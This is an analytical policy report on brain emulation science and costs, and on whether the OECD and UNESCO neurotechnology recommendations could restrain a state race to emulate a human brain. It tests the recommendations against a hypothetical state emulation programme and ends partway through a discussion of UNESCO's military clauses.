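# Could neurotechnology norms restrain a state race for human brain emulation?

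## What is brain emulation, and what would slow a race for it?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a brain into software. Researchers would scan a human brain in very fine detail, work out how its cells behave, and run the result on a computer so that it acted as the original would have. Nobody has managed this for any animal, not even a worm with 300 neurons. Some writers still think states could one day race to develop it, each afraid of what would follow if a rival succeeded first.

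Brain technology already has norms of a sort. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, adopted a Recommendation on neurotechnology in 2019. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its own in 2025. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, a success for the movement that campaigns for "neurorights". Whether norms like these could restrain a state racing to emulate the human brain depends a good deal on what the work physically involves, because rules can only restrict specific activities.

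### From a preserved brain to a running model

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) wrote the fullest recent survey of the field, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They want the field to grow, and one of them holds shares in a company that works on fly brains, but they are blunt about what is missing.

The process starts after a person dies, when technicians chemically fix the brain to preserve its structure and then remove it from the skull. Doing this well for a whole human brain is hard. The start-up Nectome has had a waiting list since at least 2018 for people who want their brains preserved within minutes of dying, and Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, paid $10,000 to join it. *Afterlife* (Costandi, 2026) reports that Nectome still does not provide the service.

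The next step is to scan the brain. Seeing a synapse, the contact point where one neuron signals to another, takes a resolution of roughly 15 nanometres. The established method cuts the tissue into slices tens of nanometres thick and images each one with an electron microscope. A newer method, expansion microscopy, soaks the tissue in a gel that swells it to about twenty times its size, so that light microscopes can pick out the synapses and dyes can mark which proteins are where. Both methods destroy the brain. Scanners for living people are far too coarse, as functional MRI resolves only about a tenth of a millimetre. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a sceptical 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that physics may rule out a non-destructive scan.

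Software then stacks the images and follows each neuron through them. It sometimes splits one neuron into fragments or joins two together, and people have to find and fix these mistakes. In the largest human sample so far, a cubic millimetre that surgeons removed during an epilepsy operation, expert reviewers spent more than three and a half hours per neuron. The first release contained 104 corrected cells out of about 16,000. At that pace, a whole brain would take some 300 billion hours. But AI is quickly reducing this work. Max Schons, who led the survey project, credits one Google tool in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026) with reducing the human share about eightyfold. This step produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.

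A connectome shows which cells connect, but not how strongly one drives another or how those strengths change as the brain learns. This is the field's weakest area. With small animals, researchers record living neurons and tune the model until it matches the recordings. No one has yet recorded every spike from every neuron in a whole brain of any species, and the best attempts on the worm *C. elegans* reach about half its neurons. In people, a probe inserted during surgery records around a hundred neurons at once, and a donor who has already died can supply no recordings. Researchers would therefore have to infer what the cells in a human brain do from their structure and chemistry, which Zanichelli and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

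Learning is even harder to emulate. Synapses change over hours and days, but the microscopes that can image them in enough detail destroy the tissue, so each sample shows only one moment. A model without rules for how synapses change might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it could not form a memory.

Running the model is the last step. Programmers turn each neuron into a set of equations, link the equations according to the map, and connect the model to a real or simulated body that supplies sights and sounds and carries out movements. In the web edition of their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model needs one to three petabytes of memory and about 10 billion billion operations a second. Meeting those needs would take a large data centre. Storing the data and moving it between chips is harder than doing the arithmetic.

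### Emulation and simulation

People use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, but the difference matters. Zanichelli and colleagues take their definitions from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original for the same inputs, by whatever method. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes of those outputs, at whatever level of biological detail its builders have chosen.

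Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. A diary holds far too little information to specify the writer's brain.

By this standard, several projects with impressive names are simulations. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with all 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips. It took roughly ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain activity, 1/120th of natural speed. The researchers had guessed the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's head, and gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. *近七千个“数字孪生脑”成功构建* (张, 2026) reported that an international team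 announced nearly 7,000 "digital twin brains" in November 2026. Each twin models 90 brain regions but no individual cells.

The same month, Stanford University launched a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes an AI model that will train on about 14,000 hours of scans from roughly 100 people, with money from private donors. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) states the goal as a predictive model for research and medicine. The model may be very useful, but the project's scanners cannot resolve single neurons. An intelligence analyst who took the headlines literally would think a rival was decades closer to brain emulation than it is.

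### How far along, and at what price

Work on brain emulation is most advanced in the fruit fly. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of more than 127,000 neurons, wired according to a real fly's connectome, in which they tuned only one number. It got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right, mostly about feeding and grooming. But the model left out learning, and its neurons stayed silent until the researchers stimulated them, unlike those in a living brain. In March 2026, the company Eon Systems put a fly-brain model inside a simulated body that walks and grooms but remembers nothing, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026). A complete map of the male fly's central nervous system, with about 166,000 neurons, followed in September; Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes it as the largest brain map to date.

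Work on mammals is far behind. The best mouse map covers one cubic millimetre of a brain that is more than 400 cubic millimetres in volume, and the human sample covers 0.00007% of a brain. The Allen Institute, a Seattle research organisation with a scientist on the survey team, wrote in May 2026 that fly and zebrafish emulations could come in three to eight years and that a human one was "likely a few decades away".

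Cost has followed a similar pattern. The first worm connectome, from the 1980s, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, while recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. A short summary of the survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, compares this trend with two budgets, $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. Dividing each budget by the number of neurons in that brain gives the cost per neuron it allows.

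| | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | about 70 million | about 86 billion |
| Budget for a connectome | $1 billion | $100 billion |
| Price per neuron the budget allows | about $14 | about $1.16 |
| Total bill at $100 per neuron | $7 billion | $8.6 trillion |
| Total bill at $1,000 per neuron | $70 billion | $86 trillion |

These figures are targets, not prices anyone has quoted. The last row is there because mammalian neurons are bigger and more branched than a fish's, and Schons puts the correction work alone at about $1,000 per rodent neuron. From there, the price would have to fall some 860-fold for a human connectome to cost $100 billion. The summary's chart shows the price falling towards $1 by 2030, but that line is based on projects on worms, flies and fish, not mammals.

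Estimates also change a lot. In 2023 a report for the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that correcting a mouse connectome would cost $7–21 billion and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. Three years later, Schons thinks the same map could be made in about five years for $100 million. For humans, he extrapolates to about $100 billion for the first connectome but guesses tens of billions for the first complete emulation, by the late 2040s, which is hard to reconcile with the connectome figure. He adds that the costs could easily be ten times higher and the date 20 to 50 years later. The LessWrong post estimates about $100 billion for a scan with today's electron microscopes, and perhaps $4 billion with an optimised version of expansion microscopy that nobody has built.

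A large state, a coalition of states or one of the biggest technology companies could pay $100 billion. The trillions in the table, which assume that the price per neuron stops falling, would be much harder to pay. For now, the price and the gaps in the science hold everyone back, even without any norm.

### Why a state might race, and why it might not bother

The argument for a first-mover advantage rests on how easily emulations could be copied and how fast they could run. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson argues that once a single capable worker exists as software, its owner could make as many copies as the hardware will hold. Skilled labour would stop being scarce, and the economy might double every month or so. Carl Shulman, in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), adds that copies of one person could cooperate far more closely than ordinary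 staff, even sacrificing themselves for the group. A government could, for example, staff a ministry with a thousand copies of one loyal and brilliant official. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) adds that an emulation on fast enough hardware could do years of research in weeks. A project that pulled ahead this way might gain what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the world.

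In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2013), Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg think the danger depends heavily on computer security. If attackers can easily steal computing power, they think emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between states. They also suggest that emulation may be safer if it arrives early, because slower computers would make the change more gradual. If so, norms that delay the work could increase the risk.

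Doubters argue mainly that ordinary AI will reach human level before brain emulation does, and that emulations would be expensive to run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* predicts human-level AI within 20 years, probably within 5 to 10, and human emulation well after that. It estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s (a widely used AI chip) or their equivalent, cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, and run at no more than about five times human speed. The post's fuller text cites a forecast of 40 million such chips worldwide at the end of 2026. That would be enough to run about 2,000 emulations if every chip were used, or 20 with one per cent of them.

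These numbers are rough, and the chip estimate rests on an appendix that its author says an AI model mostly wrote. But even if the estimate is ten times too low, the whole world could run only 20,000 emulated workers, so the copying argument mostly fails on present hardware. It becomes stronger as chips get cheaper. If the scanning and the biology take until the 2040s, cheap chips could be plentiful by then, leading to the abrupt arrival that worries Eckersley and Sandberg. Hanson instead pictures many competing owners and no single winner.

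A race does not need the optimists to be right, however. It needs two governments that each think the other might believe them.

News searches in December 2026 found no state programme to emulate a human brain, though they would probably miss a secret one. States do fund related work. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a programme to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. The work on a cubic millimetre of mouse brain came from a project of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, so the interest is not purely medical. China has started preparing a national data centre for brain-computer interfaces, devices that link a brain to a machine (Wang, 2026, *China to build national BCI data center to speed up innovation*). The military work described in *AI-powered military neurotech* (Sternstein, 2026) is about monitoring soldiers' mental states. None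 of this is emulation, but some of the tools and data would be useful for it.

### Soft law, binding law and five conditions

International norms can be binding law or soft law. A treaty binds the states that ratify it. A state that breaks one commits a legal wrong, and other states can demand that it stop and make amends. A constitution or statute is also binding, but only within one country, where the courts may enforce it. Soft law consists of international texts, such as the OECD and UNESCO recommendations, that set out what governments should do without legally obliging them to do it.

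A norm matters for a race if it acts as a brake, meaning that it leads a state to delay, limit or disclose a programme it would otherwise have pursued freely. A binding treaty may change very little if it has no inspectors, and a soft-law text can gain real force if a parliament copies it into a statute or a research funder writes it into grant contracts. For a norm to act as a brake, five things have to be true.

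1. The norm covers the activity. A rule about implants in patients does not reach a laboratory that slices up a dead brain, and a rule about brain data may or may not reach a model built from the data.

2. It applies to the state and to its military. Plenty of technology rules address companies, hospitals or universities, and defence exemptions are common.

3. It requires something a racing state would rather not do. If an ethics form and a committee meeting are enough to comply, the programme carries on at nearly the same speed. A duty to publish results, admit inspectors or wait is another matter.

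4. Somebody would notice a breach. The stages of emulation differ a lot here. The LessWrong post reckons that scanning one brain within a year would take around 16,000 microscopes and, counting the people who build them, 1,500 to 4,000 workers, about as many as a single large factory. Suppliers would notice the orders. The running of the model would look from outside like any other AI data centre.

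5. A breach would cost something. The cost might be sanctions, a court order, lost research partners, scientists who resign, or a rival that speeds up in response. It has to weigh something against the expected prize, and a government that believes in a decisive advantage will put the prize very high.

A norm has to meet all five conditions, because a racing state will look for a condition the norm doesn't meet. How legally binding the norm is affects the second and fifth conditions, though it isn't a condition itself, because binding law is more likely to apply to the state itself and to impose consequences for a breach.

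### The test programme

A hypothetical case makes conditions like these easier to judge. A state research institute holds the preserved brains of ten dead donors. All ten had signed a form agreeing to "brain research" that mentioned neither emulation nor defence. The institute scans the brains, which destroys them, then traces the wiring and builds a working model of each. It gives the models to the defence ministry, which runs them on its own computers.

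The case assumes that the science works, including the parts that nobody can do yet. It is meant to be difficult for the norms but still plausible. No device touches a living person, and no company sells anything. A civilian body does the laboratory work and a military one benefits, as often happens with dual-use research, which has both civilian and military applications. The donors did consent to something, and the extent of legal protection after death varies from place to place.

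By the LessWrong post's estimates, the ministry would need about 200,000 H100-equivalents to run all ten models at once, or half a per cent of the world stock forecast for the end of 2026. Running the models around the clock would cost between $1.8 billion and $7 billion a year, which a major power's defence budget could absorb. Scanning the brains would be slower and more conspicuous than running the models. One hall of 16,000 microscopes would need ten years to scan ten brains, so a state in a hurry would have to build several halls.

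The ten models stay separate, one for each donor. Schons expects the first real emulations to be generic instead, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to fill the gaps. A pooled model would make it much harder to tell whose brain data the ministry was using.

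## What does the OECD Recommendation ask, and does it cover brain emulation?

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology* is the oldest international norm that might apply to a state programme to emulate the human brain. The OECD's member governments adopted it on 11 December 2019, and the organisation calls it the first international standard in the field. It is about five pages long and sets out nine principles. Its definition of neurotechnology contains the word "emulate", which makes it look more relevant to brain emulation than its history suggests.

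### Written with patients in mind

An OECD working party on biotechnology, nanotechnology and "converging technologies" produced the Recommendation between 2015 and 2019, in a project called "Neurotechnology and Society". A steering group of government delegates and outside experts oversaw workshops and helped to word the principles. The participants came from government, universities, healthcare, civil society, business and philanthropy. *Issues in neurotechnology governance* (Garden and Winickoff, 2018) summarises a September 2017 consultation in Washington, where the experts wanted ethical and legal questions considered in laboratories, clinics and industry. The OECD working paper *Responsible Innovation in Neurotechnology Enterprises* gives the subtitle of another workshop as "delivering responsible innovation for health and well-being".

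Two of the project's three stated objectives mention "health-related applications". The OECD also listed concerns about the privacy of brain data, human enhancement, devices sold directly to consumers, commercial or political manipulation, and unequal access, but it did not list a race between governments to emulate a brain.

### Two readings of the scope

The Recommendation defines neurotechnology as any device or procedure that people use to "access, monitor, investigate, assess, manipulate, and/or emulate" how a person's nervous system is built and how it works. Read literally, this covers both parts of the test programme, since the institute uses microscopes to investigate a brain's structure and software to emulate its structure and function. The Recommendation does not define "emulate", and the drafters may have had something smaller in mind, such as an implant that takes over the function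 of a damaged circuit. But the "and/or" means that only one of the verbs has to apply, so the scanning would still fall within the definition.

The definition of "personal brain data" also fits. It covers data on a brain's structure as well as its functioning, provided that the person is "identified or identifiable" and that the data include "unique information about their physiology, health, or mental states". A connectome traced from one donor's brain would meet both conditions, since it would be highly specific to that donor and the institute knows whose it is. A model pooled from many donors fits badly because it may not describe any particular person. A separate question is whether a dead donor still counts as one of the "natural persons" in the text.

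A defence ministry's lawyer could argue that the Recommendation doesn't cover a project to supply the ministry with cheap expert labour, because the Recommendation is about health. Just before the definitions, the governments agreed that the "overall purpose" of the Recommendation and its principles is "to achieve responsible innovation in neurotechnology for health". The first principle is about innovation "to address health challenges", the third is about "neurotechnology for health", and the duty to inform research participants concerns brain data "collected for health purposes". The OECD's *Neurotechnology Toolkit* (2024), a guide for governments putting the Recommendation into practice, describes the subject as "novel health-related neurotechnologies". The legal text never mentions defence or the military.

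There are decent replies to the lawyer's argument. A statement of purpose does not limit scope, and no sentence in the Recommendation excludes other uses. The governments also defined health broadly, as "complete physical, mental and social well-being", and a technology that could replace much of the workforce surely affects social well-being. The best reply comes from the preamble, where the governments noted that neurotechnology developed for health "can be used in unintended manners". The ninth principle deals with unintended use and misuse. Neither passage would make much sense if the Recommendation stopped applying to a technology once someone used it outside health care.

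This last argument is persuasive, but it applies only to technology that began in health research. The institute in the test programme is a civilian body doing what its donors understood as ordinary brain research, so the Recommendation covers its work. The handover to the ministry looks like the sort of unintended use that the governments had in mind. But if the ministry had commissioned the whole project for its own purposes, nothing in it would have been "developed for health", and the narrow reading would probably prevail. Perversely, the more military a programme is from the start, the weaker the claim that the Recommendation covers it.

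No court can decide whether the Recommendation covers brain emulation. Each government interprets the text for itself, and one that is racing to emulate a human brain will prefer a reading that doesn't restrict its work.

Uses of the Recommendation since 2019 give mixed evidence on whether it covers emulation. The OECD's current web page, *Neurotechnology*, paraphrases the definition as technology to "access, monitor, assess or influence" the brain and nervous system, and does not mention emulation. A web page cannot amend a Recommendation, but the omission suggests that the people promoting the Recommendation are not thinking much about emulation. On the other hand, a French charter of 2022, which the OECD toolkit offers as an example, covers non-medical uses as well as medical ones. So does a European charter that builds on the Recommendation, according to the European Brain Council. The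 signatories evidently see no difficulty in applying the principles outside medicine, although both charters deal mainly with products for patients and consumers.

### The nine principles and the test programme

On the wider reading, the institute and the ministry would both have duties, because each principle lists things that "relevant actors should" do, and "actors" include public organisations. In 23 of the 43 items on the nine lists, the leading verb is "promote", "encourage", "foster" or "support". "Prevent" is a leading verb in only two, both about interference with people's freedom or decisions. When the governments adopted the text, the news outlet Science|Business described it as a recommendation to "pay greater attention" to the governance of possible misuse, which fairly reflects the strength of its wording.

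| Principle | Typical wording | Effect on the test programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Responsible innovation | "foster research"; "integrate ethical considerations" | Helps with funding, may slow the planning |
| 2. Safety | "encourage early consideration" of side effects | Could slow it, but only slightly |
| 3. Inclusivity | "strive to ensure" access for those in need | None |
| 4. Scientific collaboration | "support" open science | Helps |
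| 5. Public deliberation | "encourage transparent processes" | Could slow it by bringing it into the open |
| 6. Oversight bodies | "ensure" that they have the right expertise | None directly |
| 7. Brain data | "ensure" proper consent; "protect" information | Could slow it and complicate the handover |
| 8. Stewardship and trust | "encourage" best practices | Almost none |
| 9. Misuse | "anticipate and prevent"; "where possible" | Could stop the handover, if the state agrees that it is misuse |

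Principle 7 would cause the institute the most trouble. Its donors agreed to "brain research" and heard nothing about emulation or defence, while the OECD wants participants to have clear information about the "potential use" of their data. The OECD also wants actors to protect information gained through neurotechnology "from unauthorised use". This applies to any such information, not only to personal brain data, so it could cover even a pooled model. The handover could well be an unauthorised use, since no donor authorised it. But the text leaves open whose authorisation counts, and a government could reply that it had given its own.

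The institute could also fix this easily by writing a new consent form that mentions emulation and defence, then finding donors willing to sign it. Even if that took a year, the scanning would probably take longer. Getting proper consent would therefore be only a minor obstacle for a state in a hurry, unless too few people signed to supply the brains the programme needs.

Principle 9 comes closest to a prohibition. Actors should promote ways to anticipate and prevent harmful unintended uses "before neurotechnologies are deployed", so the institute should have considered the ministry's possible use from the start. But this covers only "unintended" uses, and a government that planned the handover all along can say that it intended the use. It would also have to argue that the use was not "misuse", but the Recommendation does not define the term, and the duty to take "active steps" against misuse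 applies only "where possible".

The firmer duty in Principle 9, to "anticipate and prevent", concerns attempts to influence how people decide, for example through intrusive surveillance or the manipulation of brain states. Under this principle, the ministry would find it hard to defend using its models to rehearse manipulating living people, but the principle would hardly apply if it used them as engineers or intelligence analysts. The same is true of the item in Principle 1 about preventing innovation that "seeks to affect freedom and self-determination". The emulations themselves arguably have neither, but the item does not address this because the governments were writing about human beings.

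Principle 5 calls for open communication, dialogue with a wide range of groups, and transparent appraisal of where neurotechnology is heading in the long term. A racing state that took it seriously would find it the most awkward of the principles, because such a state wants to hide its work from the public and therefore from its rivals. A real public debate about the test programme would amount to disclosure, which is one of the three things that make a norm a brake. But the principle asks for debate about neurotechnology in general and does not oblige a state to announce a particular project. The results of formal dialogues also need only influence decisions "wherever possible". A government could therefore run citizens' panels on brain implants for a decade while keeping its brain-scanning work secret.

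Early ethical review under Principle 1 would probably require the institute to hold some meetings. An ethics committee with the legal power to refuse approval could stop the programme until someone overruled it, but that power would come from national law. The Recommendation asks only that actors "integrate ethical considerations and take into account public values" when they plan and design a technology.

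The safety principle fits brain emulation poorly. The governments defined safety as an acceptable level of probable benefits and risks "to health". A surgeon can apply that definition to an implant by weighing the chance of infection against the chance that the patient walks again, but a dead donor has no health left to risk. The definition also doesn't suit the strategic dangers of a race. Two of the four items under this principle concern products' entry to the market and their safety afterwards, and the institute is not selling anything.

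Other parts of the Recommendation would help the institute. Under the first item, actors should promote neurotechnology for health "first and foremost" and foster the research behind it. Principle 4 adds research consortia, common standards, and "joint infrastructures" for sharing and archiving data. These would be valuable to an emulation programme because tracing neurons gets cheaper when laboratories pool their maps and tools. A state programme could download what it needed and share nothing in return. The open-science item has the qualifier "as appropriate", so keeping the best data secret would not clearly breach it. How much this openness would speed up a race depends on who else uses the shared data and tools.

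All of this is deliberate. *The OECD Approach to Responsible Innovation* (Winickoff and Garden, 2021) describes the underlying idea as a commitment not just to innovate more but to innovate well, so more innovation is still a goal. One item works slightly against that goal by asking actors to "foster" the alignment of public funding with "the greatest health needs". It would be difficult to justify spending $100 billion on a human connectome on those grounds while dementia clinics were short of staff. But "foster" is a weak requirement, and a defence budget would not have to meet it anyway.

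The remaining principles would hardly affect the programme. Principle 3 concerns fair access to treatment, which has no bearing on ten brains in a state laboratory. Principle 6 calls for better-qualified oversight bodies, which might eventually produce officials able to recognise an emulation project, but only if they were given access to it. Principle 8 is mostly about good business conduct, but it also asks actors to avoid "hype, overstatement, and unfounded conclusions" in their communications. Plainer press releases about "digital twins" of the brain would not restrain a programme already under way, but they might make a race based on exaggerated claims less likely.

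### What adherence commits a state to

For neurotechnology, governments chose a Recommendation, which is not legally binding, rather than a Decision, which binds every OECD member that does not abstain. According to the OECD, Recommendations carry "great moral force" in practice as an expression of political will, and adherents should "do their utmost" to implement them fully. Members that do not intend to try usually abstain. The Recommendation has no inspectorate or penalties. OECD official David Winickoff describes the means of enforcement as moral suasion and regular monitoring (Winickoff (2021), in *Neurotechnology at the OECD*).

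The OECD has leverage over countries that want to join it. OECD (2024), an annual update on its standards, describes how the OECD evaluates candidates in depth against all its legal instruments and tells them where to improve. Winickoff (2023) said in a talk that new members "must demonstrate compliance". A candidate with a programme like the one described here might have to answer questions about it, but a major power that is already a member or does not want to join would not.

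According to the OECD toolkit, 39 countries had adhered to the Recommendation by April 2024. The toolkit does not name them, and searches in December 2026 found no later figure. The OECD had 38 members when Winickoff gave his talk, so at least one adherent must be a non-member. China is not a member but could have adhered, because the Council invites non-members to do so. The searches found no evidence that it has. If all 38 members have adhered, only one non-member has, so China and Russia cannot both have done so.

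The United States, Japan, South Korea and most of Europe belong to the OECD, but China does not, so in a race between the United States and China the Recommendation may well commit only the United States. An American official who wanted to ignore it could easily argue that China had never made the same commitment.

The toolkit is the OECD's main aid to governments that want to comply. It sets out 13 goals, and for each it lists actions that governments, funders or companies "could" take. Several of these actions concern security, which the Recommendation itself barely addresses. Developers could consult national security advisers, look at the "strategic implications of technology proliferation", and run scenario exercises that draw attention to import and export controls on components. This is the closest the OECD's material comes to addressing the concerns of an emulation race. But the advice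 is mainly meant to stop technology from leaking or causing harm, and a government could follow all of it while continuing its own programme. Export controls might even benefit that government if they kept microscopes from a rival.

Some of the toolkit's examples have more force. In Germany, the national academy of sciences and the main research funder helped research institutions set up ethics committees for work with security implications, and researchers may need to take the committees' guidance into account to qualify for government funding. In the test programme, a similar arrangement could delay the institute's grant until someone had asked why the defence ministry wanted ten brain models. The German committees did not result from the neurotechnology Recommendation, and the toolkit labels them as an example from outside the field. The French charter is a neurotechnology example, but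 it is voluntary and had 34 signatories in March 2024.

### The missing monitoring report

The Council told its science and technology policy committee to monitor how adherents were implementing the Recommendation and to report "no later than five years following its adoption". The deadline was therefore 11 December 2024. After the first report, the committee has to report only every ten years.

The first monitoring report on neurotechnology does not seem to have appeared. The next annual update, OECD (2025), lists the 11 Recommendations on which committees presented implementation reports between May 2024 and June 2025, none of which concerns neurotechnology. The science committee oversees 13 legal instruments and planned to report to the Council on three of them in 2025, three in 2026 and two in 2027. The update does not name these eight, so the neurotechnology Recommendation could be among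 them. The committee has also worked on new texts, including one on quantum technologies that ministers welcomed in June 2026 (OECD, 2026). Searches in December 2026 found no monitoring report on neurotechnology, and the OECD's neurotechnology page mentions none, though it is recent enough to include a conference from March 2026.

There is no official finding on whether the Recommendation has changed what governments do. The OECD toolkit lists seven activities to support implementation between September 2020 and October 2023, all of them workshops, panels or round tables. That is normal for soft law in its early years, and some of those meetings may have influenced national policy. But the list only shows that the OECD has promoted the Recommendation, not that states have complied with it.

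The OECD's record with other Recommendations is uneven. It reports "near total implementation" of one on sustainable lending to poorer countries, but some adherents to a 1979 Recommendation on environmental assessment still have important gaps in implementation. Non-binding OECD texts can evidently work. But lending by official export-credit agencies is recorded in contracts, and governments share an interest in stopping one another from offering reckless terms. A state that believed emulation would give it a decisive advantage would see its interests very differently.

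In any case, a report on neurotechnology might be less informative than its title suggests. The OECD often gathers the information by surveying adherents, and in its update it concluded that all 11 Recommendations under review had been successful. A survey can show whether a government has a brain-data policy or a trained ethics board, but it relies on the government to disclose any laboratory it would prefer to keep secret.

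## What did UNESCO's member states agree, and what happened to the military clauses?

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology is harder to dismiss as a health document than the OECD's, and it reaches further because China belongs to UNESCO. In 2024, experts wrote a first draft that also covered military use, which the OECD's governments had left out. The draft promoted the peaceful use of neurotechnology, opposed weapons aimed at the nervous system, and called on governments to make state-sponsored projects publish their aims. Only some of that language is clearly in the text that member states adopted in November 2025.

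### Two years of drafting

Neurotechnology came to UNESCO through its International Bioethics Committee, whose report *Ethical Issues of Neurotechnology* (2021) covered brain imaging, neurodevices and brain-computer interfaces. The report said that it did not necessarily represent the views of member states. According to *Cognitive frontiers* (Radu, 2025), the committee concluded that governments should adapt existing human rights law to neurotechnology instead of creating new rights.

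In November 2023 the General Conference, the assembly of all UNESCO's member states, told the director-general to prepare a recommendation in time for its 2025 session. Yonah's *The First Meeting of the Unesco Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2024) reports that twenty-four experts met in Paris in April 2024 to start writing it. The French scientist Hervé Chneiweiss and the American professor Nita Farahany chaired the group. Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology*, a copy of UNESCO's press release, says there were more than 8,000 contributions from governments, companies, academics and the public.

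Dafna Feinholz, who runs UNESCO's ethics division, gives the rest of the timetable in *UNESCO Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2026). The public consultation took place in June and July 2024, and the experts finished their draft in August. UNESCO sent it to governments on 23 September and gave them until the end of the year to comment. From 12 to 16 May 2025, 160 experts from 80 countries met to negotiate the text. They agreed on it unanimously, according to The Sociable's *UN finalizes neurotech ethics draft, to be adopted at General Conference* (2025).

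The General Conference then adopted the Recommendation in Samarkand, Uzbekistan. *The UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, a brochure by the UK National Commission for UNESCO and its Canadian and German counterparts, dates the adoption to 11 November 2025. Smedley (2025) says the Recommendation entered into force on 12 November. UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) had already reported adoption on 5 November, probably because delegates approved the text in committee before the final vote.

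The brochure also describes the text as "negotiated word by word by all 194 Member States", but only about two in five of them sent experts to the May meeting. Even so, far more governments helped shape this text than the OECD's.

### "Predict" instead of "emulate"

For a few weeks in 2024, UNESCO's draft definition of neurotechnology mentioned emulation. *Global consultation on the first draft of the Recommendation* (Roda, Perry and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the version released for public comment, which covered technologies that "access, monitor, assess, emulate or modulate" the nervous systems of animals as well as people. This wording was close to the OECD's. By August, the definition no longer included "emulate" or covered animals, and UNESCO does not seem to have published a reason.

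The later definition has a different list of verbs. Feinholz applies the term to tools and methods that "directly measure, access, monitor, analyze, predict or modulate" a nervous system, whether the aim is to understand how it is built and how it works, to anticipate this, or to change or repair it. The August 2024 and May 2025 versions both specified software as well as hardware.

The definition clearly covers the scanning in the test programme. An electron microscope measures the structure of a brain about as directly as anything could, and the software that traces the neurons analyses that structure. The ministry could argue that running the finished model falls outside the definition, because its computers never touch a nervous system, "directly" applies to every verb in the list, and a dead donor has no brain activity left to predict. One could reply that a working model does predict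 how the donor's brain would have behaved, but this stretches the definition. The OECD's "emulate" fits this stage much better, whatever its drafters intended.

UNESCO's definition of neural data partly makes up for this. UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* (2024), the version that went to governments, defines neural data as data "about the structure, activity and function of the nervous system". These include "direct measurements of neuronal structure", such as a connectome. Feinholz and the national commissions' brochure both use the nouns "structure", "activity" and "function" too, so this part of the definition survived the negotiations.

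The consultation version limited neural data to those "of a living organism", which would have let the institute argue that its scans were exempt, because its donors are dead before the scanning begins. The August draft dropped the phrase. The definition also does not require the data to identify anyone, so a connectome pooled from ten donors would still count as neural data. The OECD's "personal brain data", by contrast, must concern an identified or identifiable person. National privacy laws also usually cover only data that can identify someone, so a government that relied on those laws alone could leave the pooled model unprotected.

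The ethical principles also apply to "non-neural" data from which someone could infer a mental state, under paragraph 17 of the adopted text, according to the legal study *Governing Mental-State Inference* (Horiuchi, 2026). The brochure's examples are eye movements and heart rate. An emulation's answers to questions might qualify if the ministry used them to work out what the donor had believed. They probably would not qualify if the ministry only wanted the emulation to write software.

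UNESCO's recommendation covers uses outside medicine, as Feinholz confirms, so it avoids the problem created by the OECD's "for health" wording. Its policy chapters deal with schools, workplaces and consumer products. A ministry that commissioned an entire emulation programme for its own purposes could not claim exemption on the grounds that the work was non-medical.

### The military passages

The August 2024 draft addressed military use most openly in paragraph 10, where the experts promoted "the peaceful use of neurotechnology" and wanted to raise awareness of the "profound ethical challenges and threats" of military and security applications. They did not ask governments to give up those applications.

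Paragraph 74 was firmer. It listed purposes for which neurotechnology "should not be used", including interrogating people without their consent, social control, surveillance of mental states, and the "development or deployment of weapons targeted at the nervous system". Paragraph 75 called on governments to require the projects they sponsor to disclose their objectives, methods, intended uses and effects on society "wherever possible". The experts accepted that some sensitive information would have to stay secret.

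| Provision | Draft of August 2024 | Press quotations from May 2025 | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion of peaceful use | Yes | Not quoted | Confirmed |
| Warning about military and security uses | Yes | Not quoted | Not confirmed |
| No weapons aimed at the nervous system | Yes | Missing from the list of banned uses | Not confirmed, probably gone |
| No social control | Yes | Yes | Confirmed |
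| Transparency in public brain programmes | Yes | Yes | Not confirmed, probably kept |
| Disclosure by each state-sponsored project | Where possible | Not quoted | Not confirmed |

The confirmed entries rest mainly on the brochure, which lists promoting peaceful use "for the good of humanity" among the Recommendation's key characteristics. The rest of that sentence closely follows the August draft's statement of aims, which did not mention peace. The negotiators may therefore have moved the reference to peaceful use from the text's scope to its aims. It is unclear whether the warning about military applications moved with it.

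The negotiators have probably removed the weapons clause. The Sociable quotes the May version of the list, which still includes social control, coercive conformity and surveillance of mental states. That version adds torture and cruel treatment but omits weapons, and the ban on non-consensual interrogation has moved to a clause about the justice system. The quoted sentence appears to be complete, so it is fairly good evidence that the negotiators had removed weapons from that list, though a separate clause elsewhere could still cover them.

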